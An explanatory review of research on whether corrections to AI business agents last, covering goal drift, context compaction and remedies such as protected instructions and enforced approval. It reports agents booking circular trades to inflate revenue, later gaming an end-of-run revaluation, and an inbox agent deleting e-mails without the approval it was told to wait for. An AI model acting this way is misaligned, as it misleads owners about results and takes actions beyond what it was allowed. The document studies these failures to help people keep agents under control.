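Adding one sentence to the instructions stopped two GPT-6 Astra agents from making the inflated trades. Sugiura and colleagues tested a warning that an auditor would review all transactions and, separately, a statement that booking revenue without economic substance was fraud and not permitted. The agents made inflated trades in all three runs without an added sentence and in none with either one. Average revenue fell from $34,514 to about $17,300, below the target, and a small profit became a loss of $2,065 with the warning and $3,896 with the prohibition. The agents sold real coffee below cost to get as close to the target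 as they could.

So a sentence from people outweighed a target that the agents were told their jobs depended on. This is encouraging, but people had written the target too, so the result only partly tests whether agents put people ahead of profit. Both the sentence and the target were in the standing instructions from the first day, so the agents didn't have to notice anything in the market or remember a correction. GPT-6 Astra proposed a circular trade on the first day of one run, before it had any sales to learn from.

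Changing what counts as profit worked less well. When the simulation revalued stock at the end, overpriced coffee no longer raised net income, and inflated trades became rare. But the two GPT-6 Astra agents then tried to influence the revaluation. Late in the run, they stopped selling their better coffee to retailers and sold it to each other at the highest price that would count in the revaluation. An owner who corrects an agent only through its measured results may teach it to influence how those results are measured.

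Nobody seems to have tested directly whether agents learn more from seeing a loss in their sales data or from being told about it. An experimenter could save a run in which the agent is selling a drink below cost and make three copies. The same loss figure would appear in the sales report in the first copy, in a message from the owner in the second, and in a message from a customer in the third. If the agent changed the price only when the figure came from the owner, it would be responding to authority and not to the information.

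### Keeping to instructions over a long run

Changing the standing instructions helps only if the agent continues to follow them. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured goal drift, an agent's departure over time from the goal it was given. Each agent managed a simulated stock portfolio and was told either to maximize profit or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. News articles and e-mails pushed it towards the other goal without ordering it to switch.

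The drift score compares an agent under pressure with the same agent left alone. An agent that puts 80% of its money into suitable stocks when left alone and 60% under pressure scores 0.2. When the goal was stated plainly, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 if the goal was to pursue profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 if it was to reduce emissions. A more forceful statement, which said this was the agent's only goal, reduced drift significantly in every case.

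Agents had more trouble with a planned change of goal, in which their instructions told them to pursue profit first and then switch to reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched almost perfectly after 64. Agents also found it easier to stop buying the wrong stocks than to sell those they already had. After a correction, a shop agent might stop ordering candles but leave the old ones on display.

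To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the agent's history with meaningless filler of the same length. Most drift scores fell well below their earlier level, so length alone wasn't the main problem. When they replaced only the agent's own past replies with nonsense, agents became more likely to drift as the nonsense accumulated. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their earlier behavior, although most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant. If it is right, every earlier example of a mistake still in the context window works against a correction. Clearing the context would then remove some of those examples along with the correction.

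These models date from 2024, and newer ones resist simple pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading experiment and found almost no drift over 30 steps in any model except GPT-4o mini. But when newer models took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, several continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the original goal. A shop owner who replaces a faulty agent with a better model but keeps the old transcript may therefore keep some of the faults.

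Menon and colleagues also changed the standing instructions mid-run, from maximizing profit to minimizing emissions. They edited the original text and sent no message about the change. GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently kept the old goal, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually switched. The models that kept the old goal may not have noticed the edit, so an owner should probably announce a new rule as well as adding it to the instructions.

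Agents also differ in whose orders they follow. When their standing instructions were to pursue profit and a user told them to lower emissions, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini followed the standing instructions in every run. The Gemini models and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning mostly followed the user. But whose orders an agent followed didn't predict its resistance to drift well. Qwen3-235B followed the standing instructions more often than the Gemini and Claude models did, and was still among the most likely to inherit drift.

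The content of a rule also affects whether an agent follows it. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports that coding agents broke rules more readily when the rules conflicted with values such as security and privacy. Violations also tended to become more common over time, particularly under pressure. An agent trained to be helpful may similarly find "refuse discounts" harder to follow than "offer a pre-order service", which would fit how Claudius responded to advice. A check the day after a correction could miss a gradual return to old behavior.

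### What the remedies can and can't do

The simplest remedy is to move a correction into text that the harness never clears. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave agents the same rules in different places, compacted the history, and then asked for something the rules prohibited. Compaction raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points when the rule had come from a user, by 45 when it was in a memory entry, and not at all when it was in the protected standing instructions. In the main tests, restoring a lost rule after compaction also ended the violations and took about 47 tokens.

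A reminder isn't always enough, though. In the inbox experiment, repeating the instruction right after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unauthorized deletions from 30 to 13. The agent's summary had often turned the task into one of deleting e-mails, which conflicted with the repeated instruction. In YC-Bench, too, agents broke rules that they were shown on every turn.

Wang and colleagues had a small model read every user message, collect any lasting instructions in a separate list, and add that list to each summary. The list kept more than 90% of the instructions, and the agent complied in 93% to 96% of test questions. Many of the people writing to a shop's agent are customers, so a list that accepted instructions from anyone would keep a customer's "everything is free" along with the owner's ban on discounts. The owner should control what goes on the list, and each entry needs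 a date and a scope so that someone can remove it when it no longer applies.

A fixed procedure, like the required price checks in Project Vend's second phase, has the agent apply the rule whenever a certain event occurs, so it doesn't have to remember an old conversation. Agents can also put a procedure into code, as GPT-6 Astra did in CoffeeBench when it wrote a trading program that accepted offers only above a minimum price. A corrected minimum in such a program would remain in effect however often the agent's context was cleared, as long as the agent kept using the program. It would also remain in effect after costs changed, unless somebody updated it.

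Requiring a person's approval works only if the software enforces it. The inbox agent was told to wait for approval, but its delete tool worked without it. If the tool had required a person's confirmation, the agent could not have deleted anything on its own, even after forgetting the instruction. The same applies to a shop agent's payment card.

But enforced approval takes up people's time. GPT-5.6 Sol made about 3,700 tool calls in a simulated year of running online stores. Approving all of them at one minute each would take about 62 hours, and a tired person might approve the bad ones too. It makes more sense to require approval only for actions that are expensive or hard to reverse, such as a large order or a sale below cost. This would limit the damage from a forgotten correction, but the agent would keep making the same bad proposals.

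### A test of retention

An owner or a researcher could measure how long a correction lasts. For example, on day 30 of a simulated year, the owner tells the agent never to sell anything for less than 10% above its cost. Each time the context window is cleared after that, a simulated customer asks for a discount that would break the rule, and the experimenter records whether the agent refuses.

The customer's request could remind the agent of the rule, so the experimenter should copy the run after each clearing, test the copy and discard it, while the original run continues undisturbed. Business Arena already has tools for saving and restarting a run in this way.

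The test also needs a comparison with agents that never received the correction, because some would refuse the discount anyway. Suppose an agent complies with probability c if the correction is still available to it and b if it isn't. If the correction survives each clearing with probability r, compliance after n clearings is

b + (c − b)rⁿ.

With c = 1, b = 0.5 and r = 0.9, compliance after ten clearings is 67%, although the correction has survived in only 35% of runs. Wang and colleagues make a similar adjustment. In one of their settings, only 11.6% of instructions survived, but the model chose the compliant answer 54.4% of the time because it had only two answers to choose from.

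Parts of several recent benchmarks would be useful for such a test. *Decision Context* (2026) gives the agent a correction about one subject and tests it on another, to see whether the agent applies the correction rather than merely recalling it. In the shop, the correction could come from a soda sale, and the test could involve a gift card or a bulk order. *HEAMS* (2026) asks each question before and after a correction and includes facts that depend on one another. For example, if the owner corrects the cost of a drink, the agent should also update the minimum price it calculated from the old cost.

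*CTXAgent* (2026) varies how many turns pass before the agent has to use earlier information, from 3 to 90 in most sessions, and records whether a compaction happened in between. This would show whether an agent stops following a correction because the text was lost or because time has passed. Similarly, *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes an intention that is missing from the context from one that is still there but no longer connected to what it was about. An experimenter can tell the two cases apart by checking the agent's context and notes at every test.

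| Result | Likely problem | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The agent agrees, but its next sale breaks the rule | It never acted on the correction | A limit in the checkout |
| Compliance drops at the first clearing, and the rule is gone from the context | The summary lost the rule | Put it in the standing instructions |
| Compliance falls between clearings while the rule is still visible | Pressure from customers, or old habits | A fixed procedure or enforced approval |
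| The agent refuses discounts on soda but gives them on gift cards | It understood the rule too narrowly | State the scope and give examples |

The experimenter should also count ordinary mistakes, because clearing the context can damage all of an agent's work. In *CompAct-Bench* (2026), agents resumed tasks from a compacted history, and even Claude Opus 5 completed only 68.5% of them. An agent that breaks the discount rule and also forgets which goods are on order has a more general problem than forgetting a correction.

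Measuring a survival rate of around 35% to within ten percentage points would take about 90 runs, but most of these business simulations use only three for each setting. In some runs, the owner should also send a second message on day 200, withdrawing the rule because the shop needs to clear old stock. If the agent still refuses every sale below the minimum after that, it has retained the rule but missed its withdrawal.
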